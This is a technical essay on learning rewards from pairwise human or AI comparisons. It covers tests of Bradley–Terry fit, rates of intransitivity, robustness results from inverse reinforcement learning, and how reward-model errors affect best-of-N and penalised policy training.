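| Additive log-odds | The log-odds of A over C are exactly the sum of the other two | The Bradley–Terry model |

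The example satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one, because 55% is less than 90%, so no other link function would fit it either. Thurstone's model, with rates of 75%, 75% and 91%, satisfies the strong condition and fails only the last, which requires the third rate to be exactly 90%, so in that case the developer only needs to change the link function.

Even if the weak condition fails, every individual may still be consistent. If three equal groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single language model can produce cycles in the same way, by using different consistent orderings on different occasions.

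This explanation is also testable. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C, so if every answer comes from some consistent ranking, A must beat C with a probability of at least p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1. The three groups meet this condition but fail the weak one. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 55% of the time, the answers meet the weak condition but fail this one. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested both conditions on the choices that ten Llama language models made between gambles. The mixture of consistent rankings described the choices better in most cases, and only one model violated both conditions.

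### Telling real cycles from noise

Cycles are common even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. If three answers are equally good and each pair gets one label, two of the eight possible sets of labels form a cycle, so a quarter of such triples look intransitive. Taking the majority of 3 or 25 labels for each pair wouldn't change this, because either answer would still be equally likely to win.

Counting cycles is therefore a weak test. In the three-answer example, one label per pair produces a cycle 26% of the time, compared with 20% under a Bradley–Terry model that gives each answer the same total wins as in the example. The direction of the cycles is much more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is exactly as likely as the reverse, at about 10% each. In the example, the first occurs 24% of the time and the reverse only 2%.

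Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, use this symmetry to build a test. They find cycles in the data at random, reverse them, and recalculate the misfit after each round of changes. The reshuffled datasets show how much misfit would arise by chance if the model were true. The test rejects the model if the original data's misfit exceeds that of 95% of the reshuffled datasets. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' taste in films, makes a simpler comparison between the share of cycles in its data and the share in simulated choices on the same pairs. The simulated choices are made either by coin toss or by a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The fitted model is the more useful baseline because almost any judge produces fewer cycles than a coin toss.

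Tests can also combine evidence from all pairs. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, simulated 30 options with ten comparisons per pair and built in two overlapping cycles. A test that counted cycles detected the misfit in 8% of simulated datasets, while a test that added up the squared gaps between the observed and fitted differences detected it in 82%. Their data recorded the size of each win, as a basketball score does, so a test on data that record only which option won would probably need more comparisons.

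The smaller the model's error, the more labels a developer needs to detect it. In the three-answer example, about 26 labels per pair would give an 80% chance of detecting the failure at the usual 5% significance level. Telling Thurstone's 91% from the Bradley–Terry model's 90% would take roughly 10,000. With a very large dataset, a developer may therefore reject the model over a difference too small to matter.

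### Why repeated labels matter

With one label per pair, we can't tell whether a choice was nearly unanimous or nearly a coin toss. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, present a test that shows why repetition helps. They fit scores to half the comparisons and use the other half to estimate the squared gap between the true probability p and the fitted probability q:

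(p − q)² = p² − 2pq + q²

If an option wins z of m comparisons with another, z / m is an unbiased estimate of its probability p of winning, and z(z − 1) / [m(m − 1)] is an unbiased estimate of p². The second formula is 0/0 when m = 1, so a pair compared only once contributes nothing to the test.

They applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare each pair of language models many times. They ran it on many random splits of the votes and compared each result with a threshold that only 5% of datasets simulated from the choice model exceeded. About 10% of the results exceeded the threshold for small groups of language models, rising to about 60% for the 21 most frequently compared. Thurstone's model also fitted worse as the group grew, so the logistic link is probably not the main problem.

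The rise from 10% to 60% may reflect a more sensitive test rather than a choice model that fits large groups much worse. Makur and Singh prove that, when people compare all pairs, the smallest misfit a test can reliably detect shrinks as the number of options grows. They also kept track of which answer appeared first, so a preference for the first answer would count as misfit. In their 2024 paper, international cricket results failed the test for most periods, partly because of home advantage. American football results fitted the model well over a few seasons but not over many, probably because the teams changed. Annotators whose standards drift could cause the same kind of failure. The Arena result also concerns whole language models, whose wins average over many prompts, rather than single answers to one prompt.

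Asking the same person again gives a more direct measure of noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their judgements after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, people who gave their usual answer 80% of the time would be this consistent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The participants were less consistent when they had first called an answer only "slightly better", and the study tested models only on the clearer choices. Ouyang's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so disagreement between annotators may be largely noise. But the two studies used different tasks, and with only 75 comparisons, the 68% could be off by several points.

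By contrast, an AI judge can mostly repeat its answer when asked the same question again, whether or not the answer is right. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had an AI judge called JEV compare pairs of statements in both orders. Where JEV gave its chosen statement a probability between 50% and 70%, swapping the order changed the winner in 11% of pairs. If JEV had chosen randomly and independently each time with those probabilities, the winner would have changed in at least 42% of pairs.

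### Calibration on held-out pairs

A developer with one label per pair can still check calibration. To do so, they group held-out pairs by the reward model's prediction and compare each group's average prediction with the favoured answer's win rate. Among pairs with predictions near 80%, the favoured answer should win about 80% of the time. If the scores are right, a plot of the win rate against the score difference estimates the link function. A curve that levels off at 90%, for example, would suggest that people answer at random 20% of the time.

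The curve could also level off because the network fitted its training data too closely and became overconfident. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) corrected for possible overconfidence in public reward models by grouping predictions in this way, using half of each dataset to adjust the probabilities. The adjusted probabilities were closer to the observed rates, but that improvement doesn't show whether the original error came from the network or from the choice model.

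Errors within a group can also cancel. In the three-answer example, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts that B beats C 75% of the time and A beats C 70%, but the actual rates are 90% and 55%. If a developer put these two pairs in one group, the average prediction and the average win rate would both be 72.5%, because the fit always reproduces C's total wins. The developer would see the problem only in the third pair, where the fit predicts that B beats A 55% of the time and the actual rate is 40%. Splitting the groups by type of answer, such as long and short, would expose more errors of this kind.

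Checking the choice model's predicted probability for a pair requires many labels of that pair. Even with ten labels, the standard error of a win rate can reach 16 percentage points. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most existing datasets have too few annotators per pair for reliable estimates, and instead generates labels with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system trained on these labels learns to predict Gemini's choice probabilities, which may differ from people's.

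### How often preferences are intransitive

Recent measurements of intransitivity come mostly from AI judges. JEV compared 80 responses in all possible pairs, and 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) formed cycles, whereas coin tosses would have produced about 20,500. In a check of 11,841 triples, weak stochastic transitivity held in 98.4% and strong stochastic transitivity in 80.2%. The order was therefore almost consistent, but for about one triple in five, no single set of scores could reproduce JEV's probabilities exactly. These percentages count tiny violations as well as large ones.

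*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports higher cycle rates for other judges on long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates leave out triples in which one answer won the first two comparisons, which rules out a cycle, so they aren't directly comparable with JEV's. Rewording the instructions may not help much. *ELSPR* (2025) describes earlier work that tried six prompt templates with limited success.

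Comparable figures for human annotators are harder to get, partly because of how developers collect the data. In datasets like those Sun and colleagues describe, each answer appears in only one comparison, so there are no triples to check for cycles. Ouyang's contractors ranked sets of answers, which gives a comparison for every pair in a set. But a ranking can't contain a cycle, so these comparisons would look transitive even if the contractor would have contradicted the ranking when shown the same answers two at a time.

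Cleaning the data can also remove evidence that the choice model is wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference data, calls human preferences "often intransitive" and treats the Bradley–Terry model as a smooth approximation to them. Its procedure corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles contradicting a trusted reward model. This may remove real mistakes, but a later test on the cleaned data would understate how often people depart from the Bradley–Terry model.

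Some cycles are to be expected. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. If there is any majority cycle, no reward can agree with every majority. But a judge can have many cycles and still be consistent on more than 99% of triples, as JEV's 639 cycles among 80 responses show.

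### Errors that comparisons can't reveal

Some errors survive every test described so far, however many labels people provide. Suppose all annotators give an answer y a bonus b(y) for sounding confident, beyond its true reward r(y). They then choose A over B with probability

σ([r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)])

Suppose people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores r + b, where r is the reward the developer wants to learn and b is a bias, such as a preference for a certain tone. The log-odds then sum to zero around every loop, the fitted model's predictions are perfectly calibrated, and more labels only make the estimate of r + b more precise. To separate r from b, the developer needs evidence from outside the existing comparisons. They can check the answers against facts or ask people to compare answers that differ only in tone, though the second method still requires someone to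 decide that tone shouldn't count.

Noise that differs between prompts but not within them is just as hard to detect, because a prompt on which people choose erratically looks like one whose answers are nearly equal in quality. Mistaking an advantage for a reward is also just as hard to detect, and so is using the wrong link function when each option has its own score and the compared pairs form no loops.

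### What held-out accuracy leaves open

Developers usually report accuracy on held-out pairs, which depends only on which score in each pair is higher. Multiplying every score by ten would leave this accuracy unchanged but make the predicted probabilities far too extreme.

A model can even reach the highest possible accuracy and still get the ranking wrong. In the earlier example where random answers led the Bradley–Terry fit to rank B above A, the fit correctly predicts 82% of new choices on the three compared pairs, and no other model could do better.

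Low accuracy is just as hard to interpret. If people pick the better answer 84% of the time, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 84% of their labels. *PEBS* (2026) cites a finding that the best reward models reach 75.9% accuracy on a benchmark of individual users' preferences. The remaining errors could come from inconsistent users, too little data about each user or a wrong choice model, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

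## Do robustness results for demonstrations hold for comparisons?

If developers can't tell from the data how wrong a choice model is, they would at least like a guarantee that a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. Researchers have looked for such guarantees in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour rather than from comparisons. This method assumes a behavioural model, which is a rule for how a person with a given reward function acts. In one common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person in state s takes action a is proportional to exp(λ · Q*(s, a)). λ is an inverse temperature, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards.

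A comparison is a one-step demonstration. The pair of options is the state, the two possible answers are the actions, and nothing happens afterwards, so Q* is the score of the chosen option. When λ = 1, Boltzmann rationality becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Some theorems about demonstrations therefore apply to comparisons without changes, but others rely on conditions that comparisons don't meet.

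### A small error that ruins the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in a behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a person's actual action probabilities and the model's. Their first theorem concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joystick. For any assumed model and any dataset, they construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of its largest possible value.

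The imagined person follows the model except for one quirk. If their reward has a particular value θ*, they are more likely to choose actions within tiny intervals around those in the dataset. The intervals are so small that the divergence stays small, but the quirk makes θ* the best fit to the observed actions. A learner who doesn't know about the quirk infers a different reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to match the dataset.

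The construction doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, which have only two possible answers. If the divergence is small for every pair, every choice probability must be nearly right, so a large error can't be confined to a tiny interval. A weaker version works for near-ties. Suppose the assumed model predicts that a person with the true reward would choose A over B 49% of the time, but the person actually does so 51% of the time. The theorem allows a dataset with only the most likely answer to each question. In that dataset A wins every time, and the fit makes A's lead in reward as large as it can. But the chance that A wins 100 comparisons in a row is less than one in 10²⁹. With unlimited data, A's fitted lead would be only 0.04.

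### A bound on the error

Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result, under a condition called strong log-concavity. Take the log-probability of any action in any state and treat it as a function of the reward parameters. The condition requires this function to curve downwards by at least some fixed amount c in every direction. If both the true and the assumed behaviour satisfy it, then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2 / c) · average divergence

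where the average is over the states that the person visits, and the divergence is calculated at the true reward. A better behavioural model then guarantees a smaller possible error.

Hong and colleagues tested this relationship in simulated grids, where an agent could reach a distant goal or settle for a nearer prize, and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Some simulated people were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. They also trained a policy to imitate ten real players, then tried behavioural models ranging from near-optimal play to this policy. In all these experiments, smaller divergences went with smaller reward errors. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Chan and colleagues also found that wrong models can cause large errors, which shrink as the models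 improve.

However, each of Hong's experiments had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With several unknowns, a single comparison always violates strong log-concavity. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and tone, and two answers differ only in accuracy. Changing the weight on tone doesn't change the probability that either answer is chosen, so the log-probability is flat in that direction and c is 0. If the answers differ in both features, we can still change the two weights together so that the score difference stays the same, and c is again 0.

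Fortunately, the condition asks for more than the bound needs. What matters is the average loss over all comparisons, and different pairs can supply curvature in different directions. The following bound for comparisons isn't in Hong's paper, but its proof is short. Let θ* be the true weights, θ̂ the best Bradley–Terry fit, and L the average logistic loss with unlimited data. Suppose L curves upwards by at least κ in every direction. Since θ̂ minimises L,

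(κ / 2) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̂)

The loss is the randomness of people's choices plus the average divergence D between the actual and predicted choice probabilities. The randomness cancels, which leaves

L(θ*) − L(θ̂) = D(θ*) − D(θ̂) ≤ D(θ*)

and therefore

‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / κ) · D(θ*)

Only the assumed model's loss needs this curvature, so people's actual choices can follow any rule. The argument also avoids a doubtful step in the published proof, which drops a term by treating it as a divergence and therefore nonnegative. That term compares the two models at the fitted parameters but averages over actions the person takes under the true parameters, so it can be negative.

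The curvature depends on which pairs people compare. In the direction of a unit vector v, it is the average of

q(1 − q) · (v · x)²

where x is the difference in features and q is the predicted choice probability. κ is the smallest value of this average over all directions and over the weights between θ̂ and θ*. It plays much the same role as connectivity does in Pukdee and colleagues' bound on sampling error. Near-certain choices again contribute little, since q(1 − q) is only 0.018 when the scores differ by 4.

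For example, suppose accuracy and tone both have a true weight of 1. Half of the pairs differ by one unit of accuracy and half by one unit of tone, and people answer at random 10% of the time. The fit gives each feature a weight of 0.89, so the squared error is 0.026. The average divergence is 0.0013 and κ is 0.098, so the bound is 0.027, only slightly above the actual error.

The bound becomes much weaker if few comparisons test tone. Suppose only 1% do, and a bias reverses people's preference on those pairs, so that they choose the better tone 27% of the time instead of 73%. On all other pairs they follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The fit gives tone a weight of −1, which makes the squared error 4. The average divergence is still only 0.0046, because almost all comparisons are about accuracy. But κ has fallen to 0.002, and the bound is 4.7. A developer who knew only that the average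 divergence was small could not tell that the tone weight had the wrong sign.

The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its parameters, but a similar bound holds for its scores. If the network can give every answer any score, the average squared error in score differences over the compared pairs is at most (2 / m) · D(θ*), where m is the smallest value of q(1 − q) between the true and fitted differences. If no difference exceeds 3, m is at least 0.045. The bound doesn't cover pairs that people never compare, unless other comparisons connect them.

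The bound also applies when people judge segments of behaviour by partial return, since the sum of rewards in a segment is linear in the reward's weights. It may not apply when they judge by regret, which depends on the best possible behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a grid where going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as the parameter increases. Comparisons based on regret can show the same pattern, so the loss may have several minima and the proof no longer works.

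### Errors that preserve the ranking of policies

A learned reward can be judged by the distance between its parameters and the true ones, or by whether it is equivalent to the true reward for some purpose. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) takes the second approach and uses two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires both rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

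Let f be the assumed behavioural model, g the person's actual behaviour, and R* the true reward. With unlimited data, the learner finds some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The assumed model is robust to g if every such R is equivalent to R*. There is also a condition on the data, which is that f must be able to reproduce exactly anything that g can produce. (Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model must give an equivalent reward when it is correct, and f and g must actually differ.)

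Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets the stronger standard only if its sole error is a wrong temperature. It meets the weaker standard, which requires only the right optimal policies, as long as the person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often in each state. A learner that assumes people always act optimally meets neither standard if that assumption is at all wrong.

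The result about temperature carries over to comparisons, because a wrong λ only rescales the learned reward. Skalse and Abate's definitions cover any data that can be calculated from a reward, so their general characterisation of robustness also applies to the Bradley–Terry model. When policies answer prompts, two rewards rank all policies the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant that can differ between prompts. The stronger standard therefore tolerates only a wrong inverse temperature. It does not tolerate even a noise level that varies only between prompts, although the learned reward still ranks each prompt's answers correctly.

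The more generous result for demonstrations doesn't hold for comparisons. In the earlier example with a hard-to-judge technical answer, people chose the better answer more than half the time in every pair, yet the fitted model ranked the best answer second. With demonstrations, the Boltzmann model can match the action probabilities in each state separately, because any such set of probabilities corresponds to some reward. A comparison model has less freedom because the same answer appears in several pairs, and its score has to account for the results in all of them.

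For the same reason, comparisons often fail the condition on the data. Ten options have nine independent score differences but form 45 pairs, so most sets of 45 choice probabilities are impossible under the Bradley–Terry model. A wrong link function usually produces such a set, as in the earlier example of Thurstone's model with three options. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore not robust to this error by Skalse and Abate's definition, although fitting it to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair still ranks all three options correctly.

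Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the condition on the data may be unnecessary for some algorithms, but they include it so that their results apply to every algorithm. When the data are impossible under the assumed model, a Bradley–Terry fit still minimises the average divergence. It therefore makes more sense to ask how large the resulting error is than to count every mismatch as a failure.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a correct reward either. The learned reward was wrong when annotators favoured confident-sounding answers and when random answers led the fit to rank B above A, even though the Bradley–Terry model could reproduce people's choices perfectly in both cases.

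### Wrong assumptions about the environment

To infer a reward from behaviour over time, a learner also has to know what the person expected each action to lead to and how much they cared about later rewards. With a discount factor of γ, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Skalse and Abate prove that the usual behavioural models tolerate no error in the discount factor or in the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of what happens after each action). The result on discounting doesn't cover environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

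Suppose a detour gives a reward of −100 at its first step and 112 at its second. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at 0.9 × 112 − 100 = 0.8, and chooses it over doing nothing 69% of the time. A developer who knows the first reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 would infer that the second is only 106.1. An agent trained on these rewards with the correct discount factor would value the detour at −4.5 and avoid it. When the two rewards are larger in magnitude, a smaller error in the discount factor can cause this.

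If the developer also used 0.95 in training, the two mistakes would cancel in this example, because the agent would again value the detour at 0.8, but they don't cancel in general. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor may not give a nearly correct ordering of policies, although Skalse and Abate had expected in their 2023 paper that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing any differences that can't affect the ranking of policies and scaling what remains to the same size. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, whichever discount factor we use to compare the rewards. They prove the same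 for errors in the dynamics.

Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by a constant times the error in the discount factor, which appears to be the opposite conclusion, but the constant can be very large. Their grids had five actions, an unknown reward between 1 and 4, and a discount factor of 0.98. If a person's discount factor were 0.97, the formula would only guarantee a divergence below about 670. The two papers also make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate's proof uses rewards that a person's behaviour can't tell apart, such as the detour above and a version with a cost of 200 and a payment of about 223.1. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which excludes such cases because the log-probabilities are flat in the direction from one of these rewards to the other.

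Comparisons by partial return don't depend on the dynamics. Suppose a door leads to a prize worth 10, but opens only half the time. A person would rather try the door, which is worth 5 on average, than take a guaranteed 4 points. A developer who thinks the door always opens would infer from this behaviour that the prize is worth 5. An agent given that reward and the true odds would value the door at 2.5 and take the 4 points. But someone comparing clips by partial return counts 10 points when the agent collects the prize, however likely that was. A developer can still assume the wrong weights for early and late steps in a clip, as in the flower-bed example, but doesn't need to know what people expect to happen after the clip ends.

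Comparisons by regret do have the problem. Regret measures each action against the best expected outcome, which depends on both the dynamics and the discount factor. It also stays the same under all the changes to the reward that Skalse and Abate's proof uses. Their theorem isn't limited to demonstrations, so it applies directly: if people judge by regret, a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. (If they compare complete episodes from one starting point and discount later rewards, a wrong discount factor can do the same, because the detour's cost and payment are again impossible to separate.)

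### Opposite rewards with almost the same data

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can lead a learner to a reward at a distance of almost 1 from the true one. This is the paper's broadest negative result, and it applies to every continuous behavioural model, meaning one where a small enough change to the reward makes only a small change to the behaviour.

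Suppose a reward R₀ values all policies equally, and let R′ be some other reward. Then R₀ + tR′ and R₀ − tR′ rank policies in opposite orders for every t > 0, however small. But as t approaches zero, both rewards approach R₀, so by continuity the behaviour they produce becomes almost identical. A tiny error can then make a person with one of these rewards behave like a person with the other.

The only property of demonstrations the argument uses is continuity, so it also covers comparisons, although the published theorem is about policies. In the Bradley–Terry model, and any other model with a continuous link, choice probabilities change continuously with the reward. In the simplest case, A's score is 0.04 higher than B's, and people choose A 51% of the time. If a slight bias reduces this to 49%, the fitted reward ranks B above A.

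People can give decisive answers when comparing segments even if those answers barely help identify the best complete route. Suppose every route to an exit passes through one of two rooms, and the agent gains 3 points when it enters either room and loses 3 when it leaves. The left room gives an extra 0.02 points. People who judge by partial return would, 99.8% of the time, prefer a clip of the agent entering a room to a clip of it leaving. Yet all complete routes are worth almost the same, and the best one depends on the extra 0.02. If the right room gave the extra amount instead, the best route would be different, but no choice probability would change by more than about one percentage point.

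This is consistent with the bound on parameter error. Skalse and Abate point out that a small reward is close to its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. So even when a small error in the choice model guarantees a small error in the parameters, it can still reverse the order of options that are nearly tied.

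The bound does protect the order of options that are far enough apart. Two answers whose features differ by x stay in the right order if their true scores differ by more than

‖x‖ · √(2 · D(θ*) / κ)

In the example with accuracy and tone, where each kind of pair made up half of the comparisons, the square root is 0.165. An answer with one more unit of accuracy and half a unit less tone has a true lead of 0.5, well above the 0.18 the bound requires. With 0.9 units less tone, its lead would be 0.1, below the required 0.22, so the bound would no longer guarantee the order. The fit would still order the answers correctly, since it shrinks both weights equally. In the example where random answers put B above A, the average divergence was only about 0.05, but A's true lead was also small, at 0.4.

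The harm from reversing a near-tie depends on why people's choices were close. If they chose A 51% of the time because they hardly cared, the developer loses little by picking B. But they may care a great deal and be unable to tell which answer is better, in which case picking B could be a serious mistake. Comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases when the inverse temperature is unknown. Skalse and Abate's distance doesn't distinguish them either, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the reward.

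### What each kind of data can identify

Even a correct model can leave some of the reward undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which rewards remain possible with unlimited data. Their results use potential shaping, which gives each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The room that gives 3 points on entry and takes them back on exit is an example without discounting (γ = 1).

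| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible segments | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start, and rewards for events that can't be reached |
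| Noiseless comparisons of all possible segments | At least the scale, and rewards for impossible events |

The noisy comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known inverse temperature, applied to the total reward in each segment or trajectory. Comparisons of segments identify the most about the reward, but only if people compare segments of every length. The theorem allows comparisons between a single step and an empty segment, which would show whether the step's reward was positive or negative. Developers usually show clips of equal length, which can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step's reward.

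Comparisons also reveal more when people make mistakes. Noiseless answers show only which segment is better, but answers with Boltzmann noise also show by how much, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. As Skalse and colleagues emphasise, this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people made mistakes 10% of the time regardless of the size of the difference, their answers would again reveal only the order. The extra information therefore comes from the link function, which is one of the assumptions most likely to be wrong.

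A developer who will use the reward in the same environment often doesn't need this information. If the model is correct, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations already determine how the reward ranks all policies there. The information matters when the environment changes. In the earlier example of the door that opens half the time, demonstrations can't distinguish a prize of 10 when the door opens from a prize of 5 for trying it, whether or not it opens. If somebody repairs the door so that it always opens, trying it is worth 10 under the first reward and 5 under the second. An agent that could take a guaranteed 7 points instead should choose the door under the first reward and the 7 points under the second.

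Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data don't determine how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes, the action's expected reward in the new environment could take any value wherever the dynamics have changed. Comparisons by partial return avoid this problem because people can compare a clip where the door opens with one where it doesn't.

If people judge by regret, their comparisons identify exactly as much about the reward as demonstrations do, and can't show what the prize would be worth once the door is repaired. Unlimited comparisons of single steps would reveal how much the optimal advantages of actions in each state differ. Since the best action in each state has an advantage of 0, these differences determine the advantage of every action. Boltzmann-rational demonstrations with a known temperature reveal the same advantages, and each kind of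 data can be calculated from these advantages.

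## Which errors in the reward reach the trained policy?

A developer may use a learned reward to pick the best of several responses, to train a system on single responses, or to train an agent whose actions have uncertain results. An error that does no harm in one of these uses can change the outcome in another.

### Picking the best response

The simplest use of a learned reward is best-of-N, in which a system generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of scores within a prompt matters, so compressing or stretching the scores doesn't change which response is kept. Sun and colleagues' definition of a correct order also covers responses to different prompts, which best-of-N doesn't need.

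Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N multiplies a response's probability by N · U^(N−1), ignoring ties, where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than that response. With N equal to 10, the top response becomes ten times as likely and the median response about 50 times less likely. A mistake that puts a bad response at the top therefore matters a great deal, while mistakes in ordering the worst responses hardly matter, because all ten candidates come from the bottom half less than once in 1,000 tries.

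Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model that agrees closely enough with people's answers also gets most of the true order right. But their overall bound guarantees the right order for more than half of pairs only if the model agrees with over 98% of answers. When people's answers are noisy, even a perfect reward model agrees with fewer than that, so the theorem can't be used to show that the model's order is right.

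### Training with a penalty

Training with a penalty for departing from the reference policy also uses the sizes of the reward differences, because the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). In the earlier example where people answered at random 20% of the time, the fit shrank the better answer's lead from 4 to 2.05. With β equal to 1, training on the true lead multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 55, and training on the fitted lead multiplies them by about 8. If the reference policy gives the better answer 1% of the time and the worse one otherwise, training on the true lead raises the better answer's share to 36%, while training on the fitted lead raises it to only 7%.

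If the policy starts with equal odds, it ends up giving the better answer 89% of the time instead of 98%. This matches how often people chose that answer because, with β equal to 1 and a direct comparison, the fitted odds are the odds of people's choices. The policy therefore reproduces the randomness in their choices as well as their preferences.

Lowering β to about 0.51 would restore the factor of 55. But a true lead of 1.8, which the fit compresses to 1.30, would then multiply the odds by 13 instead of 6.

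If the scores are in the right order, training still favours the better of any two responses, but it can move a whole category of responses in the wrong direction. Shapira and colleagues prove that a category becomes more common exactly when its average value of exp(r/β) is higher than that of the other responses. Suppose half of the reference responses use an analogy and the other half are plain. One analogy in 20 is excellent, with a true reward of 4, and the rest fail, with a reward of 0. Every plain response has a reward of 1. With β equal to 1, training on the true rewards raises the share of analogies from 50% to 58%. Now suppose people compare excellent analogies and plain responses only with failed analogies, and again answer at random 20% of the time. The fitted scores are 2.05 for excellent analogies, 0.78 for plain responses and 0 for failed analogies. They are still in the right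 order, but training on them cuts the share of analogies from 50% to 38%.

### Several steps and uncertain outcomes

When an agent collects rewards over several steps, compressed scores can change which behaviour is best even without a penalty. Suppose people compare each step with a step worth zero and again answer at random 20% of the time. A route with two steps worth 1.8 each, or 3.6 in total, then gets a higher learned total than a route with one step worth 4, just as two small leads outweighed one large lead in the earlier example.

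Uncertain outcomes cause the same problem, even when the reward depends only on the final result. Suppose a safe action always leads to an outcome worth 2, while a gamble leads to an outcome worth 4 with probability 60% and to one worth 0 otherwise. The gamble is better because it averages 2.4. If people compare each of the good outcomes with the worthless one, the fitted scores are 1.42 for the safe outcome and 2.05 for the gamble's good outcome. The gamble's learned average is 1.23, which is below 1.42, so the agent plays safe. In general, the only changes to the scores that preserve every choice between gambles are multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant.

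Zhang and Ying measured how much a wrong link function affects trained policies. They trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, on the choices of a program that compared whole runs. The program used either the logistic link or a linear one, under which the choice probability rises in a straight line with the difference in return until it reaches 1. All methods started from the same policy, which imitated an expert, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

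| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

The first three methods assume the logistic link. Online DPO, which collects new comparisons as the policy changes, lost 43% of its return on HalfCheetah when the link was linear, but only 3% on Hopper. ZPG makes a small random change to the policy, uses the inverse of the logistic function to estimate how much the return changed, and adjusts the policy in proportion. Zhang and Ying explain that with the wrong link it still moves in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. (Their own method, which needs no link function, lost 3% or less.)

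They attribute the losses to the mismatch between the assumed link and the true one, but that can't explain all of them. The evolution strategy keeps whichever policy wins a comparison, without assuming a link, yet its return on Hopper fell by 22%. Answers under the linear link may have been less informative in that task. The differences between methods were also much larger than the effect of the link.

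### Errors on responses that people rarely compare

Training changes which responses the system gives, so it can carry the policy to responses on which the reward model has hardly any data. To see how this limits any guarantee, let r be the true reward and r̂ the learned one. Let π* and π̂ be the policies that maximise the penalised objective J under each. Then

J_r(π*) − J_r(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r]

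because π̂ does at least as well as π* under r̂, and the penalties cancel. If no score is off by more than e, the loss is therefore at most 2e. But a developer usually knows only the average error over the responses that people compared. The last term averages over the responses that the trained policy gives, and training favours exactly those responses whose scores are too high.

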